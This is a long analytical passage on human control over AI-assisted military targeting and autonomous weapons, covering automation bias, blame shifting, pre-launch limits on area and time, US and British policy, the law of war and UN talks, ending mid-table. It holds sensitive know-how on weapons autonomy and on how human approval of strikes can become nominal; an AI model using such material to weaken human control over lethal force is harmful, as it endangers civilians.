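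To find out whether the software caused the mistakes, an army could use a method from *Beyond AI advice* and give a control group of officers the same files without the software's recommendation. If the control group approved just as many of the bad targets, automation bias would be an unlikely explanation.

Planting errors to test reviewers is dangerous during a war, because a missed one could lead to a real attack. The army could block planted targets from reaching a weapon, but if the block failed, somebody might die. Exercises are safer, but they will probably overstate somewhat how well reviewers catch errors, because reviewers under less pressure are likely to check more carefully. Testers should therefore reproduce the real workload. They should also follow each refused nomination to see whether it stays refused.

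### Blame without control

Human approval that catches almost no errors can still determine who takes the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

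One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought too much cooling water was flowing and shut off the pumps supplying it, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and nothing showed that somebody had left an important valve in the wrong position two days earlier. News coverage still concentrated on human error.

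DiNapoli describes the 2017 collision of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The crew had become confused about which station was steering the ship. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, but civilian investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences.

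An officer who approves 1,000 targets a day is in a similar position. The log will record that this officer approved the furniture truck as a target, but it may not record that a commander set the quota, that an engineer chose the confidence threshold or that the file contained no video.

Blame can also shift from people to the technology. Küsters and Conradie worry about technology that absorbs responsibility for wrongful deaths, so that no person answers for them. The same system can shift blame in either direction. While nobody outside is asking questions, "the software recommended it" may be enough to protect everyone involved. After a public disaster, officials need someone to blame, and Elish expects crumple zones to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

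Operators don't always take the blame when a system fails. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Its operators could not see the fault, and investigators had already spent months on it before the public heard of it. If an army recorded what each reviewer could see and how long they had to review it, it would be easier to blame the right people.

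### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but states haven't agreed on what this means. DiNapoli compares definitions from four organisations, including the ICRC. All four require adequate information or awareness, and three require some ability to intervene. None includes freedom to refuse without penalty, though the other requirements may achieve little if that freedom is missing.

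*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of such control. It sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

**Tracking** requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them, so that different facts could lead to a different decision. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a truck that is carrying rockets. If the officer would also have approved it had the truck been full of children, the system wasn't tracking the reason that matters most, even though the target was lawful. Planted errors test this in practice, because they change the facts and show whether the decision changes too.

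**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also recognises that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

The two requirements can easily fall to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap. The officials' account of Minab suggests a similar mismatch between what some staff expected Maven to check and what its maker considered its own responsibility.

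Under the theory, a person can control a weapon and still use it wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it, and is guilty for that reason. Control also doesn't depend on approving each attack. Someone who deploys a weapon with a sound understanding of how it will behave may have meaningful control without doing so, and a person who approves every strike may still lack it. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

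Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into engineering requirements because they don't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in existing work and make the idea easier to apply. A catch rate is much narrower, but an army can measure it.

### If the software is better than the reviewer

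Some people think a weak check does no harm when the software makes fewer mistakes than people do, and human intervention does sometimes make things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely.

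A reviewer can be less accurate than the software and still improve the result. Suppose 2% of the software's nominations are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those but also rejects 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 nominations, the software makes 20 mistakes and the reviewer makes 59, missing 10 wrong nominations and rejecting 49 right ones. But because the reviewer catches the other 10 wrong nominations, the share of approved targets that are wrong falls from 2% to about 1.1%.

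Whether this is worth the 49 lost targets depends on how much harm a delay would do. One wrongful refusal could kill the crew if the target is an incoming missile, but staff can recheck a building that will still be there tomorrow. The objection is therefore strongest in missile defence and weakest for planned attacks on fixed sites such as Minab.

A nominal check can also do harm by making other people less careful. Suppose a commander would normally accept a confidence threshold at which 5% of nominations are wrong, but chooses a looser one at which 10% are wrong because he believes reviewers will catch most errors. If the reviewer is the hasty one, 9.2% of approved targets are wrong, compared with 5% under the stricter threshold and no reviewer at all.

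The software's advantage may also disappear without warning, for example when it snows or when refugees fill the roads and change the base rate. If the share of nominations that are wrong jumps from 2% to 30%, about 8% of the targets approved by the careful reviewer in the table's first row will be wrong, compared with 28% for the hasty reviewer. The careful reviewer's refusals also rise from 6.5% to 27.5% of all nominations, which should alert somebody to a fault. The hasty reviewer's refusals rise only from about 1% to 4%, which a busy headquarters could easily overlook.

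If tests with planted errors showed that reviewers couldn't tell wrong nominations from right ones even with good information and enough time, the approval step would do little except supply someone to blame. The army should then stop counting it as a safeguard, and either not use the software for those targets or find another way to control what it strikes.

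## Can limits set before launch replace approval of each target?

An army that can't rely on its reviewers can restrict the weapon before launch instead. People then decide what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, but nobody approves individual targets. This can work where everything that might trigger an attack is a lawful target and will remain one until the weapon switches off, but few places on land meet that condition for long.

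### Moving the decision to the map

The boldest case for replacing approval of each target with limits set before launch is the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), by Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI. Carey writes that requiring a person to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine". Approving each attack takes a working link, time to decide and an operator who can give it enough attention. Ukraine's drone commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the link, and operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review. Carey thinks a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because when a person approves a strike in seconds, the machine's judgement is presented as theirs.

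"Effectively dead" is too strong. Carey concedes that fibre-optic drones are an exception, and a person still chooses the target under last-mile autonomy. But the argument holds even if approval fails only where jamming and workload are worst, which is where armies most want autonomy.

Carey would hold commanders responsible for two earlier decisions. One is which program to use. The program sets the classes of target a weapon may engage, the rules it applies and how much it does without a person. Captains of warships with the Aegis system already choose among such programs and don't approve every interception. But a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory in one flight, and no single program suits all three.

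For the other decision, commanders would divide a map of the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each, and set an autonomy ceiling, the most that software may do there without a person, for a limited time. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone certified for the task could attack a defined class of target by itself. The ceiling would be lower in a cell with a hospital. The drone would carry the map on board and change its behaviour when it crossed a boundary or at a set time, even if its link was jammed. Afterwards, investigators could ask who had rated the cell, on what information, and whether the drone should have been certified.

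In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that planning by a trained and certified staff supplies the human judgement a launch requires. The staff would work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux also wants the Pentagon to redefine "the loop" to include design and planning, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. That would make "human in the loop" a useless label, because it would apply both to a carefully bounded drone and to one released over a city for a week.

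Both authors present their proposals as extensions of existing practice, and Carey cites the kill box, an area on a map that commanders open and close to attack. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) traces its history in US doctrine. In the 1991 Gulf War, the boxes were roughly 30 nautical miles on a side. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners divided each box into nine squares of 10 by 10 nautical miles, or about 340 square kilometres each. Under the 2005 rules, aircraft could attack ground targets in an open box without further coordination with the headquarters that had set it up.

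Kill boxes served largely to keep friendly aircraft and artillery out of each other's way, and in 1991 scout pilots supplied information about the targets inside. The precedent shows that an army can control attacks by area and time, but not that opening an area can replace identifying what is in it.

### What each limit does

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that before activating an autonomous weapon, commanders must judge the lawfulness of every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Limits make this judgment possible by reducing the number of things that could happen.

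A limit on target type reduces the number of civilian objects that resemble a target. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that attacks the type of utility truck soldiers use, which fleeing civilians may also be driving. Unlike a submarine, which is always a military object, a borrowed truck is also a lawful target only during its military use. But restricting a weapon to tanks does not prevent it from attacking a tank parked beside a clinic.

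**Area** determines which objects the software will encounter. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. If its errors are independent and it detects seven buses before it finds an armoured vehicle, it has a 52% chance of attacking a bus (1 − 0.9⁷). Trumbull would launch it at night, keep it 500 feet from schools and fit a smaller warhead. With the same error rate, the drone would encounter fewer buses, and those would probably be empty. But the plan depends on how local people use the buses, and a town under attack may use them to evacuate people at night.

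A drone can also keep to a boundary only as accurately as it can navigate. With the inertial error used earlier, it could be 180 metres off after ten minutes. To be sure of staying inside a cell one kilometre square, it would have to keep 180 metres from every edge, which leaves 41% of the cell. After 20 minutes the error would be 720 metres, and no part of the cell would be safe to use. Carey answers that engineers can measure this drift and refuse to certify a drone for cells that are too small to allow for it.

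A limit on **duration** gives the situation less time to change. A limit on the **number of attacks** caps the damage when the other limits fail. If 5% of strikes are wrong, independently of one another, a weapon that makes 20 strikes has a 64% chance of at least one wrong strike, compared with about 10% for a weapon that makes two. The cap matters even more when the software repeats the same error, since it could destroy 20 farm trucks instead of two.

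### How long does an empty area stay empty?

Suppose a force has cleared an area of civilians, and civilians then enter it at an average of 0.2 an hour, independently of one another. The chance that at least one has entered after t hours is

1 − exp(−0.2t).

The probability of at least one arrival is 5% after 15 minutes, 18% after one hour, 63% after five hours and over 99% after 24 hours. If arrivals are proportional to area, quadrupling the area has the same effect as quadrupling the time, so a limit on either is of little use without a limit on the other.

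Not everyone who enters the area is hit. If every arrival is a vehicle and the software wrongly attacks 2% of civilian vehicles, wrong attacks occur at a rate of 0.004 an hour, and the chance of at least one during five hours is about 2%. A commander might accept that risk, but an army that opened 40 such areas for five hours each would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong attack. These risks also leave out harm to people whom the software correctly ignores but who are standing near a real target when the weapon explodes.

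It is also optimistic to assume that civilians arrive independently, because they often move together and for the same reason, such as a rumour of a safe road. If the arrival rate rises tenfold for an hour, the chance of an arrival in a 15-minute window during that hour rises from 5% to 39%.

Another assumption in the model is that the area was empty at the start. If there is a 10% chance that the search missed somebody, the chance that a civilian is present during a 15-minute window is about 14%. Even a one-second window leaves it at 10%, because a time limit protects people who might arrive later but does almost nothing for those already there.

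### Open sea, an evacuated front and a city

The table shows how long a window can last before the chance of an arrival reaches 5%. The rates are invented, and the areas start empty.

| Place | Civilian arrivals per hour | Longest window |
|---|---|---|
| Closed area of open sea | 0.01 | About 5 hours |
| Evacuated front line | 0.2 | About 15 minutes |
| City street | 200 | About 1 second |

The case for replacing approval of each target with limits set before launch is strongest at sea, because ships are few, large and visible from a distance. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work over open ocean or at high altitude.

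Even so, closing an area doesn't guarantee it is empty. In December 1988 a US Navy jet fired a practice Harpoon missile at a target ship off Hawaii. The missile had no explosive charge, but it homed on an Indian freighter, the *Jagvivek*, and killed a crewman. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean and given four days' notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The captain said he had followed a course the missile range gave him and was told 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the danger area. If he was right, the limit failed because the people enforcing it had lost track of a 550-foot ship in peacetime.

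An evacuated front line looks similar on a map, but the people still living there are much harder to find than freighters. Daily Excelsior's *Brief ceasefire opens perilous escape window from Kherson's riverside kill zone* carries an Associated Press account of Kozatske, a Ukrainian village less than two kilometres from Russian-controlled territory. Nataliia Diadiuk, 53, one of a handful of residents left, hangs a white towel on her gate and carries a white rag so that drone operators will know she is a civilian. During a local ceasefire in the autumn of 2026, rescuers brought out 180 people from the riverside communities and the city of Kherson, some of whom had been cut off for nearly two years. *Ukrainian forces evacuate civilians around Kherson Oblast during Oleshky ceasefire* (Hyatt, 2026) gives an earlier count of 167, including 21 people with limited mobility.

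A staff officer could easily have rated Kozatske as empty, since most of its houses are abandoned and almost nobody moves in the open. Kozatske is not a rare exception, because many civilians live within drone range of the front. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) reports that short-range drones caused 19% of the civilian casualties that UN monitors recorded in Ukraine in October 2026. That is about 450 people killed or wounded. Most of those drones probably had pilots, so the figure is little evidence about autonomous weapons, and having a pilot does not protect civilians if the pilot is willing to hit them.

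In a city, limits on time and area do almost nothing to protect civilians, because any window and area large enough to be useful will include some. The remaining protection is to limit the weapon to a narrow type of target, but this doesn't help people near the target. The ICRC would confine these weapons to situations with no civilians present. Carey would allow autonomous attacks even in a cell containing a hospital if the weapon's certified rating were high enough, so civilians' safety would depend heavily on tests that may not resemble the conditions of the attack.

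### Facts that change after launch

Both sides of the proportionality test, civilian harm and military advantage, can change while the weapon is searching. Trumbull gives the example of a drone that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles, looking for tanks. The commander can't know whether it will find one in an open field or one driving through a town.

Trumbull replies that the law requires a reasonable judgement made in good faith on the available information, not certainty. Carey adds that proportionality is largely a judgement about a place, which a commander can make in advance. These are good answers for a small, uniform area, because if the worst possible strike there would be proportionate, all the others would be too. They are much weaker for Trumbull's 100 square miles, because a commander can easily calculate that the probability of a civilian arriving is 63%, and so can't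 call the arrival unforeseeable.

Software could instead make the judgement during the mission. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed that commanders assign weights to the items on a law-of-war checklist and let the software optimise across them, keeping a log for later audit. The commander would be accountable for the weights. But someone would have to decide in advance how many destroyed tanks would justify a child's death, and the software would still have to detect that a child was present.

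A commander who loses the link to a drone also can't call off its attack after learning that it should stop. The Kherson ceasefire, for example, began on 27 October. A drone launched the evening before with a 24-hour window and no link would have kept searching for targets after the ceasefire began.

An expiry time is a partial substitute for recall. With a 15-minute window, no weapon would keep searching for targets for more than 15 minutes after the news arrived. The ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if nobody can switch them off, and Carey's drones would fall back to their most restrictive mode. The ICRC also argues that a commander may have to choose a different weapon if one that allows intervention is feasible to use. Jamming is therefore a weak justification for launching a drone that nobody can stop when a fibre-optic drone can reach the target.

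### Shells, missiles and weapons that search

Defenders of prior limits point out that armies have always acted on earlier decisions. For example, nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, or a cruise missile that has no radio link.

Even a person watching live video may see a change too late to stop a strike. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. NATO's commander said the airman guiding the bomb had less than a second to react. A technical critic estimated a much longer time, but the committee that reviewed the attack for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, concluded that even on that estimate the airman probably had less than seven or eight seconds. He then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the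 bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee recommended no investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the second attack showed recklessness.

The comparison therefore holds for delay. Any weapon that takes time to arrive acts on old information, and a person controlling it in flight reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The comparison with a shell fails for the choice of target, because a shell doesn't choose among objects. War on the Rocks makes the same point about fire-and-forget munitions, which carry out a human decision rather than make one. The difference in risk can be large. Suppose a civilian car is at a random location in an area of 100 square kilometres. A shell aimed at a fixed point, with a lethal radius of 50 metres, endangers about 0.008% of the area. A drone that searches the whole area and wrongly attacks 2% of civilian cars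 is about 250 times as likely to hit that car, because it can attack anyone who resembles its target profile anywhere it searches, not only people near an aim point.

Searching can also make a weapon safer. A shell fired at a tank that drives away before it lands will hit whoever has taken the tank's place. A drone that searches for a tank and finds none can end its flight without attacking.

Some older weapons fall between those that attack a target chosen by a person and those that search for their own. A person chose the target for the Harpoon missile that hit the *Jagvivek*, but the missile's guidance system locked onto that ship instead. Weapons that search are designed to select a target after launch, which was a defect in this attack on a known ship.

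The comparison works in an example from a 2018 US working paper to the UN, which Deveraux quotes. An autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be like artillery fired at that complex, because the whole area is a military objective. Which building the software picks makes little legal difference, as long as the harm to any civilians there would not be excessive. A petrol station beside an apartment block, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, doesn't meet that condition.

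### Why limits tend to widen

The ICRC says that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene. It also says these constraints are loosening as armies develop weapons for attack as well as defence.

The reasons are in the proposals themselves. Deveraux accepts that allowing only easily distinguished targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, would address the most pressing concerns, but objects that it would make the weapons less useful. He prefers to forbid particular actions and leave the rest to commanders, and would let brigades or even battalions release the less controversial weapons. Carey warns that programming a drone for the most cautious case gives up most of the benefit of autonomy. Both are right that strict limits make these weapons less useful, and a commander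 who is losing ground will notice this every day.

Staffing also favours longer windows. A stretch of front 100 kilometres long and 25 deep contains 2,500 cells of one square kilometre. Suppose 5% of them, or 125, are open at any time, and an officer needs five minutes to check each one before renewing it. With 15-minute windows, the army needs about 42 officers on duty at all times. With five-hour windows, it needs about two. Larger cells would also save work, but each would be more likely to contain an occupied farmhouse.

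Carey expects AI to become better than people at rating cells, and would welcome maps that software drafts and commanders approve. But one commander renewing 125 cells every 15 minutes would have about seven seconds for each, less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. Approval of the map would be as nominal as approval of the targets. An army could test for this by the same method, marking a few inhabited cells as empty in an exercise and counting how many the commander refuses to open.

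## What human role do military doctrine and international law require?

Neither the main US policy on autonomous weapons nor the law of war requires a human in the loop, although officials often say that the rules keep one there. Both make people responsible for attacks, but neither specifies how many steps of the targeting chain a person must carry out. Both also contain little about software that only recommends targets.

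### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", which Just Security says is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level changes with the environment a weapon operates in.

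The standard is vague enough to cover both a ship's crew under missile attack and staff planning next week's strike on a building. But without a definition, it is very hard to show that any particular weapon fails to meet it.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) takes the phrase to mean broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

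The directive's less well-known requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and must stop or request the operator's input if it can't. Testers must try it against an adaptive enemy. The controls must make clear to trained operators what they have to do and what the weapon will do. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

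By these standards, a commander who lets a drone attack in a small, carefully searched area for 15 minutes has exercised more judgement than one who releases it over a town for a day, although neither has approved any specific target. The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", without giving a number.

### Approving the weapon instead of the attack

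Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, but they approve the type of weapon rather than each use. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They check that the design takes account of risks to anyone who isn't a target, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings and use.

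A weapon that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs this review even if its crews intend to use only the semi-autonomous mode. It needs another review if its algorithms, targets or environment later change substantially. If developers retrain its recognition software every few weeks, how often it needs review depends on which changes count as substantial.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

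- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for defence cover only weapons that attack equipment. But a crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment, so this limit wouldn't have protected the British airmen whom a Patriot battery killed in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole review for urgent military need, and the directive's definition of fielding leaves out tests, exercises and experiments.

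Some weapons are exempt from the review because of how crews use them. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The practice missile that hit the freighter *Jagvivek* would probably have qualified as semi-autonomous, since the crew had chosen a target ship and the Navy had closed the area.

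Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 13 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 550 square kilometres. If the drones may search that whole area, a semi-autonomous weapon can do much the same thing as an autonomous one without the senior review.

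### The update due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year. The deadline was 3 September, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week that it was approaching. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

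The Pentagon has meanwhile been setting up a command for the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan dated 30 November for the command to start operating by October 2027. Vincent reports deadlines for choosing a commander, creating robotics careers and consulting Congress on the command's powers, but none that concern the directive.

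NSPM-11 gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could do that, and arguably someone who reviewed the results the next morning and changed a setting could too. The memorandum accuses rival countries of neglecting human oversight, but it doesn't require a person to approve each US strike.

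Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, warns that the update could radically change the US approach. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, is less concerned. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons but thinks Congress could usefully require by law that humans make the decision to use force.

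The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, without telling the public, is firmer evidence of where policy is heading. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale introduced at the start, that is a move from level 5 to level 6 if the person has time to object, and to level 7 or above if not. The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

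The same document warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas that require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any.

A chapter about the future doesn't authorise anything now, but it influences what officers train for and what the services ask companies to build. The equipment may therefore already be designed for a person who only monitors by the time anyone changes the formal rule.

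Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Another official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The second official was wrong about the directive, which defines weapons that attack without further action by an operator and explains how to get them approved.

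The officials' assurance may be largely true of current practice. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the Pentagon could change its practice without amending any rule, and "critical" could cover a great deal or only the final approval. President Trump made a similar promise in April, telling *Time* magazine that he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

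### A supplier's refusal

The AI company Anthropic briefly tried to impose a stricter condition than the government's own by insisting that humans make the final decision to use force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld a designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

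NSPM-11 later required agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of AI that US forces depend on. Mondaq reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower and concerns companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. A government has good reason not to let a supplier switch off software in the middle of a war. A limit that both sides agree on before delivery doesn't give the supplier that power, though they may later disagree about what the limit means.

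Anthropic's condition applied only to the final decision, so it did not restrict most of the targeting chain. The Pentagon used the company's tools in its operations against Iran.

### Britain and other countries

British policy is worded slightly differently from the American policy. A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules for AI, JSP 936, refer to "appropriate human oversight", a phrase that The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares with the American one. A person can be involved in an attack without judging anything, and oversight may mean only watching, so both British phrases allow at least as much automation as "judgment" does. One advantage of JSP 936 is that it applies to AI in general, so it should also cover software that only recommends targets.

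In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* that Britain must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, because its adversaries won't accept the same limits. The Greek news site in.gr (2026) reports that he considered this consistent with existing policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes the same debate as being about whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets.

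Carns has the better reading of the 2022 wording. The phrase lets the level of human involvement vary with context, so it never guaranteed that a person would choose each target. The government was still using it in December, when the defence readiness minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

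Critics in Britain want firmer limits. Cole and Wilkinson write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government has strengthened its commitment to its plans for military AI. Overton criticises the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry can't find out whether the human involvement it considered appropriate was enough.

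Semafor reports that other NATO members are also debating whether to relax their limits. Because members can attach reservations to the alliance's targeting doctrine, two officers in the same headquarters may work under different national rules. Italy, for example, attached a reservation about when a crew must identify a target.

The clearest public statements of Israeli and Ukrainian policy come from official announcements and the militaries' replies to criticism. Israel's rule that analysts must examine each proposed target independently is stricter than the US directive, which doesn't require anyone to examine individual targets. But if the officers who described Lavender are telling the truth, the rule made little difference to their work. Ukraine's assurance that a human makes the decision to strike is also hard to reconcile with its tests in Crimea.

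### What the law of war requires of people

The most relevant legal duty is to take precautions. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but the duty is widely accepted as binding on all states under customary law.

People who plan or decide on attacks can't pass the duty to verify targets to a program, because a court can't hold a program responsible. But the law doesn't specify how they must verify a target, so they may use software. If software were much better than tired analysts at noticing a school, a commander who refused to use it might be failing to do everything feasible. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where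 in the kill chain they can use AI.

What is feasible depends largely on the time available, so planners who choose when a war begins, as at Minab, must do far more to meet the duty than an air-defence crew with a minute left to act.

The law doesn't require a human to approve each strike, but it does make some kinds of approval inadequate. An officer who signs off on a nomination in 20 seconds, despite having the time and satellite images for a proper check, has probably not done everything feasible to verify the target.

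States that joined the protocol must also review each new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The US directive also requires legal reviews, including for semi-autonomous weapons. These reviews work best for weapons that behave the same way everywhere, such as a rifle, which a lawyer can approve once. No review before purchase can cover every place where a commander might use recognition software.

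The Pentagon is also speeding up some reviews. In September 2026 Hegseth told the services to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, will not get an extensive review. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon, which is reasonable when enemy drones are already attacking a base. But supervised weapons that defend bases can also be exempt from senior review, so this faster legal review may be one of the few outside checks on a weapon that could shoot down a friendly aircraft.

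### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, and a five-day review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block them.

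The conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, Anews reports. It did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026. The mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument, so states can begin writing rules before deciding whether to make them binding. The experts will recommend a legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. They must also consider how existing law applies to these weapons and whether it needs further development, according to UA.News.

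Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point. After ten years of talks, states have agreed for the first time to work out an instrument, but those that oppose binding rules have not yet conceded anything.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Under its proposal, a drone that attacks whatever its software classifies as a person would be illegal. Harpy, which attacks radars, could remain legal with limits on where and for how long an army used it. In October, 163 states, about five in six UN members, supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the talks in Geneva require consensus, so a single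 state can block an agreement there.

The United States and Russia have argued for years that existing law is enough, and have resisted a binding treaty. Russia has also wanted each state to decide how people should control its weapons. Britain also used to consider existing law sufficient, but it joined the November consensus.

The United States has long preferred the word "judgment" to "control" in talks on autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a drone without a radio link into an area that staff have searched may have used good judgment, but can't control the drone after launch. A treaty that required continuing control would prohibit that attack, while one that required only judgment could permit it. States that agreed to a treaty containing both words might still disagree about whether the attack was legal.

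### Software that only recommends

The rules on autonomous weapons would affect the strike on the covered truck only near the end of the targeting chain. The table shows what they require at each step if an unarmed drone films the truck, separate software nominates it as a target, and an officer approves an attack with a guided missile.

| Step | US directive on autonomy | Law of war |
|---|---|---|
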